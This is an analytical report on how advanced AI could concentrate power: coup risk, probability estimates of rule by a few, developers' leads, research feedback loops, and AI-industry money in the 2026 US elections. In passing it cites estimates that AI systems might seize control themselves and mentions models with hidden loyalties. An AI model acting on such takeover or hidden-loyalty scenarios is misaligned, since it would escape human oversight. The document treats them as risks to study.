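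All of this requires AI far more capable than anything available when the report appeared. Loyal systems pose little threat of a coup until armies and ministries depend on them, so governments have a chance to act each time they sign a contract for one. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and let no one person command enough of it to stage a coup. They also want outsiders to audit models for hidden loyalties and developers to share their best capabilities with more than one institution. They believe such measures could make the risk very low if work began immediately, though they concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards.

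Some protections against one danger would increase another. 80,000 Hours points out that closer government oversight of AI companies would make it harder for an executive to seize power but could make it easier for an official to do so.

### How likely is it?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, gives the most explicit estimates. The writer, who uses the name nonplus, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. The figure assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) arrives this century, and that somebody solves the alignment problem, so that these systems do what their controllers want.

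Both assumptions lower the overall chance. If the chance of superintelligence this century is 80%, and the chance of solving alignment is 60% if it comes, multiplying these by 23% gives an overall chance of about 11%. Some of the remaining cases are also bad. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks AI systems could take control themselves, in which case no human would rule. In Christiano (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he puts the chance of that at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

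The estimate rests on personal judgment at every level. nonplus combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates, and gave wide ranges. Dividing a question into smaller ones can expose contradictions and show people exactly where they disagree, but it doesn't add evidence. Small differences in the estimates for each step also compound. If a route to power has four steps and each has a 50% chance, the whole route has a chance of about 6%. Someone who gives each step 60% gets 13%, more than twice as much.

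Some people think such numbers do more harm than good. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* urges readers to examine the pathways and assumptions behind seemingly precise claims about catastrophe. Its two writers have long experience of environmental debates but say they have no special expertise in AI, and they were criticising predictions of AI doom in general. Their advice is sound here too, and nonplus makes it easier to follow by listing the routes separately and stating that the inputs are guesses. Even a reader who ignores the 23% can learn something from which routes seemed most likely.

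The 18% in Saeri and colleagues' survey of AI risk specialists looks similar but doesn't confirm the figure, because the specialists were estimating the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from a much broader category. Agreement between the newsletter, the report on coups and the 80,000 Hours profile isn't independent support either, since Hadshar works at Forethought and helped to write two of the three.

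### Why heads of government matter most

Most of the risk that nonplus describes involves a head of government. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to a risk of about 8%, roughly a third of the total. nonplus rates these routes lower mainly because a government can see a company on its own territory gaining power and can step in. Police can enter the company's data centres, and a ministry can cut off their electricity.

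One of the two main routes to rule by a few begins with an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI. An autocrat has already weakened the courts, the press and rival parties, and depends mainly on generals, police chiefs and officials, whom AI could make unnecessary. Ben Buchanan, who advised the White House on AI, warns in GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?* that AI could greatly strengthen surveillance, censorship and crackdowns. He also thinks China may be dangerously overconfident about its ability to control the technology.

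The other is a partnership between the elected head of a democracy and a leading AI company. The politician has lawful command of the army and police, and the company has the best systems and the people who understand them. At present each can obstruct the other. In their dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons with the Pentagon, Anthropic objected to some uses of its model, and the government retaliated. An alliance between the two would have removed this check on their power.

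If these judgments are even roughly right, moving control of AI from companies to a single government would reduce the smaller part of the risk and could increase the larger part. Choosing a trustworthy chief executive for an AI company would also help less than the argument for responsible developers implies, because a president could replace or overrule the executive.

### Would it have to be bad?

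People could live in great comfort under rule by a few. World output is about $110 trillion a year. If AI made it ten times larger and the rulers gave away a tenth of the new total, everyone on Earth would receive about $13,000 a year without working, which is close to the present average output per person. Rulers wouldn't need to be especially generous to do this, because they would still keep nine-tenths of all output.

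Past rulers also had a selfish reason to let their subjects prosper. Mancur Olson, in "Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development" (1993), compared a secure autocrat to a bandit who settles in one place. A roving bandit takes everything, but one who stays will take less and even build roads, because richer subjects pay more tax. This reason would disappear if machines produced the wealth. The subjects would then be a cost to the ruler, and their comfort would depend on the ruler's goodwill.

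A secure ruler might also be less brutal. Autocrats jail critics partly because critics can bring them down, and a ruler whom nobody could remove would have less reason to do so. 80,000 Hours finds this argument plausible but weak, since spite and fanaticism would remain. Rulers can also feel threatened when they are safe. Stalin had defeated every serious rival by 1936, yet his police shot hundreds of thousands of people over the next two years. If a group of twenty-five ruled, its members would also have reason to fear one another.

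Good people might end up in charge, but the ways of gaining power don't favour them, for the reasons given in the discussion of a sole developer. The worst outcomes are also so bad that someone who thought a kind ruler nine times as likely as a cruel one could still reasonably reject the gamble. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people between 1975 and 1979, until a Vietnamese invasion removed them. A regime with AI soldiers and no foreign enemies could do the same, and no one would be able to intervene.

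A few rulers, even kind ones, would bring fewer values to decisions about the future than a larger group would. *The value of moral diversity* argues that differences among powerful people make moral trade possible, in which each group gives way on what it cares about less. If one group cares most about wilderness and another about religious freedom, both can get most of what they want. A single ruling group might never consider one of these goals. But groups with incompatible values can also obstruct or fight one another, and a united leadership could act faster in an emergency.

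80,000 Hours also worries that errors could become permanent. Many educated Romans saw nothing wrong with slavery, and a Roman government able to fix its values forever would have kept it. A thoughtful ruler might reflect more carefully than a distracted electorate, but would hear fewer objections, especially from people harmed by the ruler's mistakes. Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that it matters less who rules than whether people can remove bad rulers without bloodshed. Democracies choose badly quite often, but voters can choose again at the next election.

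The remaining case is a ruler who is kind, wise and certain to stay that way. Ball holds that no amount of scientific progress or economic growth would justify the loss of individual autonomy in the long run. Someone who cares only about welfare could accept such a ruler, but would have to trust the ruler, the successors and the AI systems that enforce their decisions, with no way to correct a mistake about any of them. A trial period would make the choice much easier, but the public could end the trial only if people outside the ruling group had kept enough power to take back control.

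## Could one developer gain a lasting lead?

The public has a better chance of keeping some power while several developers remain close competitors. Customers can leave a chatbot that favours its owner, and rivals can lobby against a rule that one company is seeking and that would shut them out. A developer with a lasting lead, meaning one that rivals can't close however hard they try, would escape these limits, though a government could still impose others.

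The four views depend on competition between developers in different ways. Falling prices require it, and so does the expectation that AI companies will be one lobby among many. The case for responsible developers assumes a careful company that is far enough ahead to slow down safely, but close enough to the others for someone to correct its mistakes. A small group could rule much more easily if it alone had the best systems. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI argues that commercial competition gives users more choice and limits the concentration of power. This argument serves OpenAI's interest in continuing to compete, but the record since 2023 mostly supports it.

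### How often the lead has changed

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI models into a single score. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in early 2024. First place then changed hands 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks. After GPT-4, OpenAI's o1 held first place the longest, for just over three months.

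These figures overstate the rivalry between companies because they include cases where a company's new model beat its own previous one. Epoch AI lists the reasoning models that set records from September 2024, and four of the first five came from OpenAI (o1-mini, o1, o3 and o3-pro). The other, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the lead on 31 March 2025 and lost it to o3 sixteen days later. A company could therefore lead for much longer than seven weeks by replacing its own models.

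The lead has also stayed in the United States, which has produced every model at the front of the index since 2023. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen months. Competition among American companies does little to reassure the governments of other countries, such as China or Kenya.

Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model, so these models show how much of the leaders' ability is widely available. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that since January 2026 the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. The real delay may be longer, because the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. Open models were also about seven months behind on Epoch's test of reasoning about furniture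 assembly from photographs. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as the public tests suggest. It adds that the private results may exaggerate the gap, because some testers run open models through outside companies that may not run them at full quality.

The open models are seven or eight months behind but good enough to compete for real work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) says that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that produced most of Anthropic's growth. Both models come from Chinese companies, which could stop publishing their models if they reached the frontier and had more to gain from secrecy.

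Business customers have changed suppliers too. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in "2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise" that OpenAI's share of business spending on access to language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025. Anthropic's share rose from 12% to 40%, and Google's from 7% to 21%. Menlo owns part of Anthropic and so has a financial interest in the result, but Anthropic's higher reported revenue in the third quarter of 2026 is consistent with its estimates. OpenAI lost nearly half its share in two years, which is good evidence against a lasting commercial lead. However, the three companies together still took 88% of the spending in 2025.

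### When AI speeds up AI research

All of this evidence comes from a period when people did most of the research. A research feedback loop, in which AI systems speed up the development of better ones, could make the past a poor guide to whether a lead would last.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that such a loop could be very strong. They estimate that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year. In AI, they estimate that the computing used for developers' largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year, and that better algorithms make each unit of computing about three times as effective each year. Improvements after the main training, such as teaching models to use tools, add another factor of about three. Together, these multiply to more than 30-fold growth a year. While AI does only a small part of the world's research,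 this growth hardly affects the total. Once AI does as much research as people do, the total starts to grow at close to AI's own rate.

Developers now report that AI does a substantial part of their research. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work. Anthropic used its own models to rate it, so the figure is less reliable than one from an outside audit would be. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) says OpenAI reported 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day worked by a person.

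Speeding up researchers' work doesn't speed up research by the same factor, because experiments still take time. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which researchers spend 50 thinking and programming and 50 waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips. If AI makes the thinking and programming ten times faster, the project takes 55 days. Even if that part took no time, the project would still take 50 days, so the pace could at most double. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept a similar limit when they predict that progress will be fastest in fields such as mathematics and computer science and slower where experiments are expensive.

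OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes the company's faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and less to automation, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). The frontier on Epoch's index has risen along a roughly straight line since September 2024, which doesn't show a runaway process. But Pachocki thinks AI may help to find improvements in pretraining as early as 2027, and a runaway process that had just begun wouldn't yet have changed a two-year trend much.

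### Would the loop keep going?

A loop sustains itself only if AI's ability to do research grows faster than the problems get harder. Suppose each major improvement doubles the amount of research that a developer's AI systems can do, and the first improvement takes twelve months. If each new improvement requires three times as much research as the last, the next two take 18 and 27 months, and progress slows. If each requires only one and a half times as much, the next two take 9 months and a little under 7. The times would keep shrinking, and all the later improvements would arrive within three years of the first, unless the developer ran out of chips, electricity or things to discover. Nobody has measured these growth rates well enough to know which case applies.

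A self-sustaining loop still wouldn't necessarily put one developer out of the others' reach. If two companies follow the same path four months apart, both speed up when they reach the same stage, and the second stays four months behind. But faster progress would widen the capability gap between them. At 14 points a year, four months of progress is about 5 points on the index. At four times that rate, it would be about 19 points, more than twice the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A four-month delay hardly matters to customers today, but it could then decide a contest over hacking or military planning.

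The delay itself grows if the leader can use something its rivals can't. A company that sells its best model to everyone, including researchers at other developers, shares much of the benefit of the loop. One that keeps the model for its own staff speeds up only its own research, but it gives up revenue, which is a serious cost for companies with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing bills. If AI researchers became valuable enough, however, using the model to build its successor could pay better than selling it.

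Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones, according to Playtech's *Sam Altman avertizează că AI-ul evoluează prea repede și cere limite*. Amodei conceded that the wait is much shorter than the 60 days he had previously supported.

### Models that the public can't use

Public rankings mostly compare models that outsiders can test, but in 2026 developers withheld some of their models' strongest abilities from the public. In April, Anthropic shared its model Claude Mythos with leading cybersecurity companies to help fix thousands of software flaws the model had found, according to Mowshowitz in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. In September, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities, according to Axios.

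There are good reasons for such restrictions. A model that finds flaws in banks' software is much less dangerous if the banks can fix those flaws before criminals get the model. But restricting access also lets the developer and its chosen partners do things that nobody else can for a time. Anthropic may have chosen its partners very well, but people outside that group had no part in the choice.

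Governments have also begun to decide who gets access. The Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, and Altman told staff that the government would approve each customer individually during the trial period, according to TVN24's *Bilion albo nic. OpenAI może opóźnić debiut na giełdzie*. Inc. Russia reported that in June the administration also placed export restrictions on Anthropic over possible vulnerabilities in its Fable model, and that the company temporarily closed access to the model. A government that approves customers can limit how a developer uses its lead. It can also give its own agencies and favoured companies first use of the best systems, which would move the advantage from a company to a state.

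Outsiders can't easily tell how far ahead an unreleased model is. OpenAI has proposed comparing models partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. It published its own scores, but nobody else can check them because the tests use its private code. Pachocki admits that the scores are hard to compare between companies and miss some gains from step-by-step reasoning, InfoCom reports. Until evaluators can run the same tests inside several companies, the four-month and seven-month gaps will cover only released models, and one developer could have a larger lead in private.

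### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A developer with a long research lead might turn it into an economic one. Suppose a company produces 1% of world output and doubles its production every year, while everyone else's grows by 3% a year. If world output starts at 100 units, after seven years the company produces 128 units and everyone else produces about 122, so the company produces slightly more than half of the total.

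If an actor starts with share s and grows at a yearly rate g while everyone else grows at h, it will hold half the total after ln((1 − s)/s) ÷ ln((1 + g)/(1 + h)) years. This number changes a great deal with the growth rates.

| Actor's yearly growth | Everyone else's growth | Years from 1% to half of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | About 7 |
| 100% | 50% | About 16 |
| 30% | 3% | About 20 |
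| 100% for three years, then 10% | 3% | About 43 |

No AI company is close to the starting point of 1% of world output, which is about $1.1 trillion a year. A company's contribution to output is what it sells minus what it buys from other companies. After computing and infrastructure costs, Anthropic's contribution was at most about $7 billion in the third quarter, or about 0.03% of world output. If that doubled every year, Anthropic would need more than twelve years to reach half of world output. Its revenue grew about 13-fold in a year, but from a small base and by selling to existing businesses. Growing that way, it would run out of customers long before it outgrew the rest of the world economy.

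Physical production is the most obvious obstacle. After seven doublings, the company would need about 128 times its original output of electricity, machines and materials, unless it used them far more efficiently. A chip factory takes years to build, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid research to bring explosive industrial growth, which would require AI systems and robots that can build more factories and robots. That would shorten the delays, but ordinary factories would still have to build the first generation of robots.

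Trade also weakens the assumption that everyone else keeps growing by 3%. A company that buys chips from Taiwan, power from Texas and copper from Chile enriches its suppliers, and the owners of whatever is scarcest can charge the most. Its customers also gain if cheap AI makes them more productive. When the others grow by 50% a year, as in the table, the company needs sixteen years. It could avoid enriching its partners by making everything itself, but it would first have to build those industries and would give up many sales.

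Other companies would also copy what worked. If output doubles every year, a similar rival four months behind produces about 79% as much as the leader. Copying that quickly would prevent a single winner, but three companies could still outgrow the rest of the world together while competing fiercely, and most people would have little more say than if one company dominated.

Governments could tax or break up a company long before it reached half of world output, provided they acted while they were still stronger, but no foreign court could break up a country. The United States already produces about a quarter of world output, so if it grew by 10% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would reach half in about seventeen years. Reaching half is therefore more plausible for a large country with a lead in AI than for a company, which fits nonplus's judgment that most of the danger involves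 a head of government.

### Shutting rivals out

A developer could gain a lasting lead without outgrowing the world if it could stop its rivals from getting chips. Altman called this outcome terrible in a briefing to OpenAI's staff, where he described three ways the AI race might end. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported the briefing, which he gave in the week of 13 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026).

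The international regulator that Altman preferred would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities. It would audit the most powerful systems before release and monitor how much computing power developers use. Separate companies could keep competing under a common limit. OpenAI had proposed something similar in 2023, and the difficulty is still that the agency would need the cooperation of every country that builds frontier models, including China.

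He called the second route the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The leading developers would merge or work under one organisation, as European physicists do at the CERN laboratory, and supply models to the participating countries. This would remove the pressure to release a model before a rival does. It would also deliberately create a sole developer, so the participating governments would have to restrain it in place of competitors.

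In the third, which Altman called the "Eliezer plan", one developer is first to build AI that improves itself, becomes overwhelmingly rich and cuts off everyone else's computing. He described the last step as melting the other companies' GPUs, the chips that train AI models. The name refers to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, who had used burning all the world's GPUs as an example of how a powerful AI might stop others from building a dangerous one. His aim was to prevent a catastrophe, not to remove a company's competitors. Inc. Russia reports that some employees took the name as a dig at Anthropic, because Yudkowsky has links to people there. Altman said he had included the plan only for completeness.

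He had raised this objection before. In July he told a podcast that it would be a long-term disaster for one company, person or model to have more power than the rest of the world combined, even if that brought some safety in the short term. But a chief executive has a strong incentive to tell employees that he opposes a monopoly.

The third plan would be hard to carry out by purely commercial means. Chip makers would have to prefer one customer to many, even though that customer could later dictate prices to them. Google designs its own AI chips, so a rival couldn't cut it off by buying everything Nvidia makes. Hacking other companies' data centres to disable them would be quicker, but it would mean attacking some of the most valuable companies in the United States and the governments that use them, so a developer would need to be confident of defeating the response as well as its competitors.

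Altman said OpenAI would decide within a year which route to support, and complained that hardly any of the proposals for limiting the speed of AI development were workable. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* similarly describes how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up their own standards body, which Meta and Nvidia oppose because they say it would protect the three largest developers from smaller competitors. If Meta and Nvidia are right, the rules might make it too expensive for anyone else to catch up, preserving a lead that no company could hold by research alone.

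## Does AI money decide elections and laws?

Rules on AI can protect the largest developers or restrain them, so developers and their investors have good reason to care who writes them. Two networks of campaign groups spent at least $117 million on the American midterm elections of November 2026, according to Bloomberg's totals. One, Leading the Future, wanted lighter regulation and got most of its known money from the founders of an investment firm and from OpenAI's president and his wife. The other, Public First, wanted stricter rules and got much of its money from Anthropic. It is much harder to find out whether any of this money changed a result.

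### How the money is meant to work

Federal law bars companies from giving money to candidates for Congress. But since two court decisions in 2010, they have been able to give unlimited amounts to super PACs, committees that campaign for or against candidates but may not fund or coordinate with them.

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and shares a strategist with it, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* (2026). In 2024 Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a California congresswoman running for the Senate, and about $40 million to help unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Most of its advertisements didn't mention crypto. Porter lost badly and might well have lost anyway, but other politicians could see that the industry might spend heavily against them if they opposed it. In 2025 Congress passed a law the industry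 wanted, with the votes of about a hundred House Democrats. HR NEWS (2026) summarises the method as building a very large fund, using it to punish opponents, and giving to allies and possible allies in both parties.

This kind of spending works mainly through fear. Suppose each of forty state legislators has a 30% chance of sponsoring a strict AI bill, and seeing the industry pay for a campaign against a colleague lowers that chance to 20%. That one campaign would reduce the expected number of sponsors from twelve to eight, but nobody could identify which legislators it had deterred.

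Super PACs get more for their money in primaries, where a party's voters choose its candidate, because few people vote, all the candidates belong to the same party, and many are unknown. In a safe district, the primary winner also almost always takes the seat. Leading the Future focused on primaries because it thought it could make candidates better known there and shape their approach to AI policy, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

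Nonprofits can also run issue advertisements without disclosing who paid for them. Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, started a campaign of about $7 million to promote data centres in Ohio, Kansas, Wisconsin and other states, and reportedly had about $50 million available, according to Newspim, a South Korean news agency.

Lobbyists work on the wording of laws by bringing legislators research, draft amendments and warnings about jobs. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in "Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy" (2006) that lobbying mostly helps legislators who already agree with the lobbyist get more done. Lobbying costs much less than campaigning. OpenAI reported $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, less than a quarter of what Leading the Future later spent on a single House primary.

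### Who paid and how much

Leading the Future, a group started in August 2025, wants Congress to set one national framework for AI in place of differing state rules. Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026), part of a tracker that compiles filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), shows that four people gave $75 million of the $75.5 million the group's main committee had raised by the end of March 2026. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm has invested in OpenAI, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million together. The committee passes money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans.

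Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First in response. It favours transparency rules for frontier developers and limits on chip exports, and it wants states to keep their own AI laws. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News (2026). Anthropic has disclosed a gift of $20 million, and The Intercept reported that the company barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's money on elections. Such a condition has limited effect, because a group can spend the restricted money on staff and issue advertising and use other donations for campaigns. Dario Amodei and other Anthropic staff also gave about $3.2 million in their own names, according to Citation Needed's *Public First* (2026).

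| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | One federal framework that overrides state rules | Stricter rules, with states free to set their own |
| Main known donors | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | Anthropic and its staff |
| Total spending in Bloomberg's report | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spending on federal candidates in FEC data | About $37 million | About $26 million |
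| Largest campaign | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for Alex Bores |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The totals and win counts come from a Bloomberg article that NDTV Profit republished. The totals are larger than the FEC figures because the FEC data cover only independent expenditures, meaning money spent for or against a named federal candidate. They leave out salaries, most issue advertising and spending on state elections, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Florida's race for governor. Public First supplied its own total. Its FEC figure combines $18.5 million for its Democratic committee with $7.9 million for its Republican one, which comes from Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). Outsiders can't check most of the remaining $37 million.

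Leading the Future also looked richer in its announcements than in its filings, and a fund meant to frighten politicians works better if they think it is large. It reported having more than $70 million in the bank at the start of 2026, according to Fox News (2026). The main committee's FEC report shows $39.3 million on that date, after sending $10 million to its two affiliates in December (Leading the Future, 2026). The other $20 million or so may have been with the nonprofit, which doesn't have to disclose its donors.

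Voters also can't easily see what the money buys. In May 2026, Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) announced a complaint alleging that Think Big and American Mission had each paid nearly all their money to a single company and so hidden the final recipients. Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed in June, gives the allegation some support, since it lists one firm in Sparks, Nevada, as the recipient for television advertising in both New York and Utah.

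### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote the RAISE Act, which requires developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan, Leading the Future made him its first target. Think Big had spent $6.5 million against him by two weeks before the Democratic primary, according to its June filing, and $8.16 million in total, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). Bores lost on 23 June. With 85% of the vote counted, his Assembly colleague Micah Lasher had 39.1% and Bores had 35%.

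Outside groups also spent heavily to support Bores. Public First's Democratic committee spent $15.03 million, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026). Earlier reports gave $13.2 million, probably because late filings hadn't arrived. Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary* lists about $2.5 million more from two other super PACs by early June. A group backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on Lasher. That brings the totals to about $18 million for Lasher or against Bores, and about $17.5 million for Bores.

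The attacks may have cost Bores four points, but they may also have helped him, because they let him run as the man the AI industry feared, and Public First would probably have spent much less on him without them. Lasher also had the support of the governor and the retiring congressman. The campaigns' own polls don't settle the matter. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reports that each side gave Transformer a poll suggesting that its own advertisements were working, and that the two polls had starkly different results.

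The victory also cost Leading the Future donations. After the race, OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, which was three times the cost of the campaign against Bores. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't give again.

### The South Carolina Senate race

Darline Graham took over her brother Lindsey's Senate seat after he died in July 2026. Trump had won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024, so the seat looked safe for a Republican. Graham wanted to build more data centres, while her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called for a two-year pause on approving them. Leading the Future paid for ads supporting Graham in the last weeks of the campaign, but she lost with 46.5% of the vote.

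News reports put the network's spending on her at between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, while Citation Needed's FEC tally puts it at $5.2 million. Of that $5.2 million, a new committee for pro-data-centre candidates spent $2.51 million, according to Transformer's *Building the Future* (2026), and American Mission spent the rest. Articles that mention only one committee, or that appeared before the last filings, will give a smaller sum.

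Graham's defeat is too little evidence for Public First's Carson to conclude that supporting data centres can't help a candidate. A national swing against Republicans could explain her defeat even if data centres played no part. Democrats also took Senate seats in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, all states that Trump had won by double digits, according to The Nation's *8 Takeaways From Progressives’ Biggest Night in a Generation*. In CBS News' exit poll (2026), only 38% of voters approved of the president. Graham had held office for less than four months, and the main Republican Senate super PAC was worried enough to spend $5 million on her, according to CBS News' *GOP super PAC pours $5 million into Darline Graham's South Carolina Senate*. Her defeat also doesn't show that the advertisements failed, since she might have lost by more without them.

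### Why win rates mislead

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races, but many of them were going to win anyway. Suppose 40 of its 48 candidates ran in safe seats with a 95% chance each, and the other eight ran in even contests. On average, 42 would win without anybody spending a dollar, one more than the 41 who did. (Two of the network's races were still undecided when Bloomberg counted.)

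Most of the real seats were like this. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that in the general election Leading the Future supported candidates in seats most people considered safe. An analysis by The Intercept, relayed by HR NEWS, found that the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. Most of Leading the Future's candidates in close races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

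Public First's 59% is no better as a measure. The group backed several Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans, and it spent more than half of its recorded campaign money on Bores. Both networks also supported Kevin Hern, the front-runner for the Republican Senate nomination in Oklahoma, so a win for him would count as a success for both sides of the argument about regulation.

Spending on likely winners can still be useful to donors who want a politician's gratitude more than a different election result. But the politicians they support may still take positions they dislike. Ben McAdams of Utah received $1.1 million in support from Leading the Future and then called for "federal guardrails". Byron Donalds, the new governor of Florida, came out in favour of state AI rules that the network's funders oppose.

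### What would show an effect

Testing whether money decides elections requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. In "The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections" (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments in which campaigns contacted some voters and left others alone. Their best estimate of the effect on whom people chose in general elections was zero. They did find effects in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels. Television advertising is harder to withhold at random, so Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti compared neighbouring counties in different television markets, where similar people see different advertisements. In presidential elections, they found, the advertising changed vote shares but not overall turnout. The AI networks' preference for primaries therefore fits the research, and researchers could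 repeat the television study in primary districts that are split between two television markets.

It is harder to tell whether money decides laws. In "Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed about forty studies of donations and votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of the tests, donations had no significant effect or appeared to make legislators less likely to vote as donors wanted. They also pointed out that companies would donate far more if donations reliably bought policies worth billions.

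Money may matter more before a vote, though. In another experiment, Kalla and Broockman had a campaign group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings. When the request said the attendees were donors, senior officials were three to four times as likely to make themselves available. A meeting can affect which amendments a legislator offers or which bills get a hearing, and neither shows up in a list of votes.

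Researchers could compare members of the new Congress whom Leading the Future supported with similar members whom it ignored. Simply comparing supported members with all the others would exaggerate the effect of the support, because the network picked people who already agreed with it. To test for deterrence, researchers could check whether state legislators planning to run for Congress sponsored fewer strict AI bills after the attack on Bores than colleagues with no such plans. Without such evidence, the claim that AI money frightened legislators is plausible but unproven. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center told Scripps News that the spending was "absolutely working" and would pay off in the new Congress, but he offered this as a prediction.

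### What voters think

Most American voters distrust AI, and the campaign didn't change that. In a March 2026 NBC News poll, 57% of registered voters said its risks outweighed its benefits, according to Newsmax's *Poll* (2026). In NBC's November exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. The polls asked different questions, so the apparent increase in distrust may not be real. Bloomberg reported that voters in 43 cities also approved limits on data centres. However, Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning or required approval.

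Whether AI decided many votes is less clear. More than half of voters called AI data centres a major factor, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), but about nine in ten said the same of government corruption and the cost of living. People readily agree that an issue matters when a pollster asks about it. When voters had to choose one issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. Most Republicans opposed a data centre in their own area but still voted for Republican candidates.

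Public opinion can still restrain legislators who fear it might decide the next election. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would fear angry voters more than pro-AI spending. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's "Testing Theories of American Politics" (2014) gives some reason to doubt this. They examined 1,779 proposed policy changes and found that average citizens' views had almost no independent effect on what the government did, after accounting for the views of the affluent and of organised interest groups. Other researchers replied that middle-income and rich Americans usually want the same thing. On the 185 proposals where majorities of the two groups disagreed, the rich got their way only slightly more often, 53% of the time.

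### The fight over state laws

Congress can pre-empt state laws, meaning that a federal law overrides them. Companies reasonably argue for this because complying with fifty sets of rules is expensive, especially for small developers. But pre-emption also means that a company has to persuade only one legislature, and Congress can remove the state rules without replacing them.

The industry's allies have tried several times to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, since a president can't repeal them himself. By June 2026 he and congressional leaders were again pushing for legislation, according to a statement by the campaign group Demand Progress that Radio Free (2026) reposted.

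Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, warned supporters of AI regulation after the election that it needs sixty votes in the Senate. Blocking a law is much easier than passing one, but the network's main aim, federal pre-emption of state AI laws, also needs sixty votes. If Congress does nothing, the laws of New York and California stay in force, so the network can't achieve that aim only by blocking legislation. Deadlock protects state laws, but it also leaves Public First without the federal laws it wants.

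### State laws that developers support

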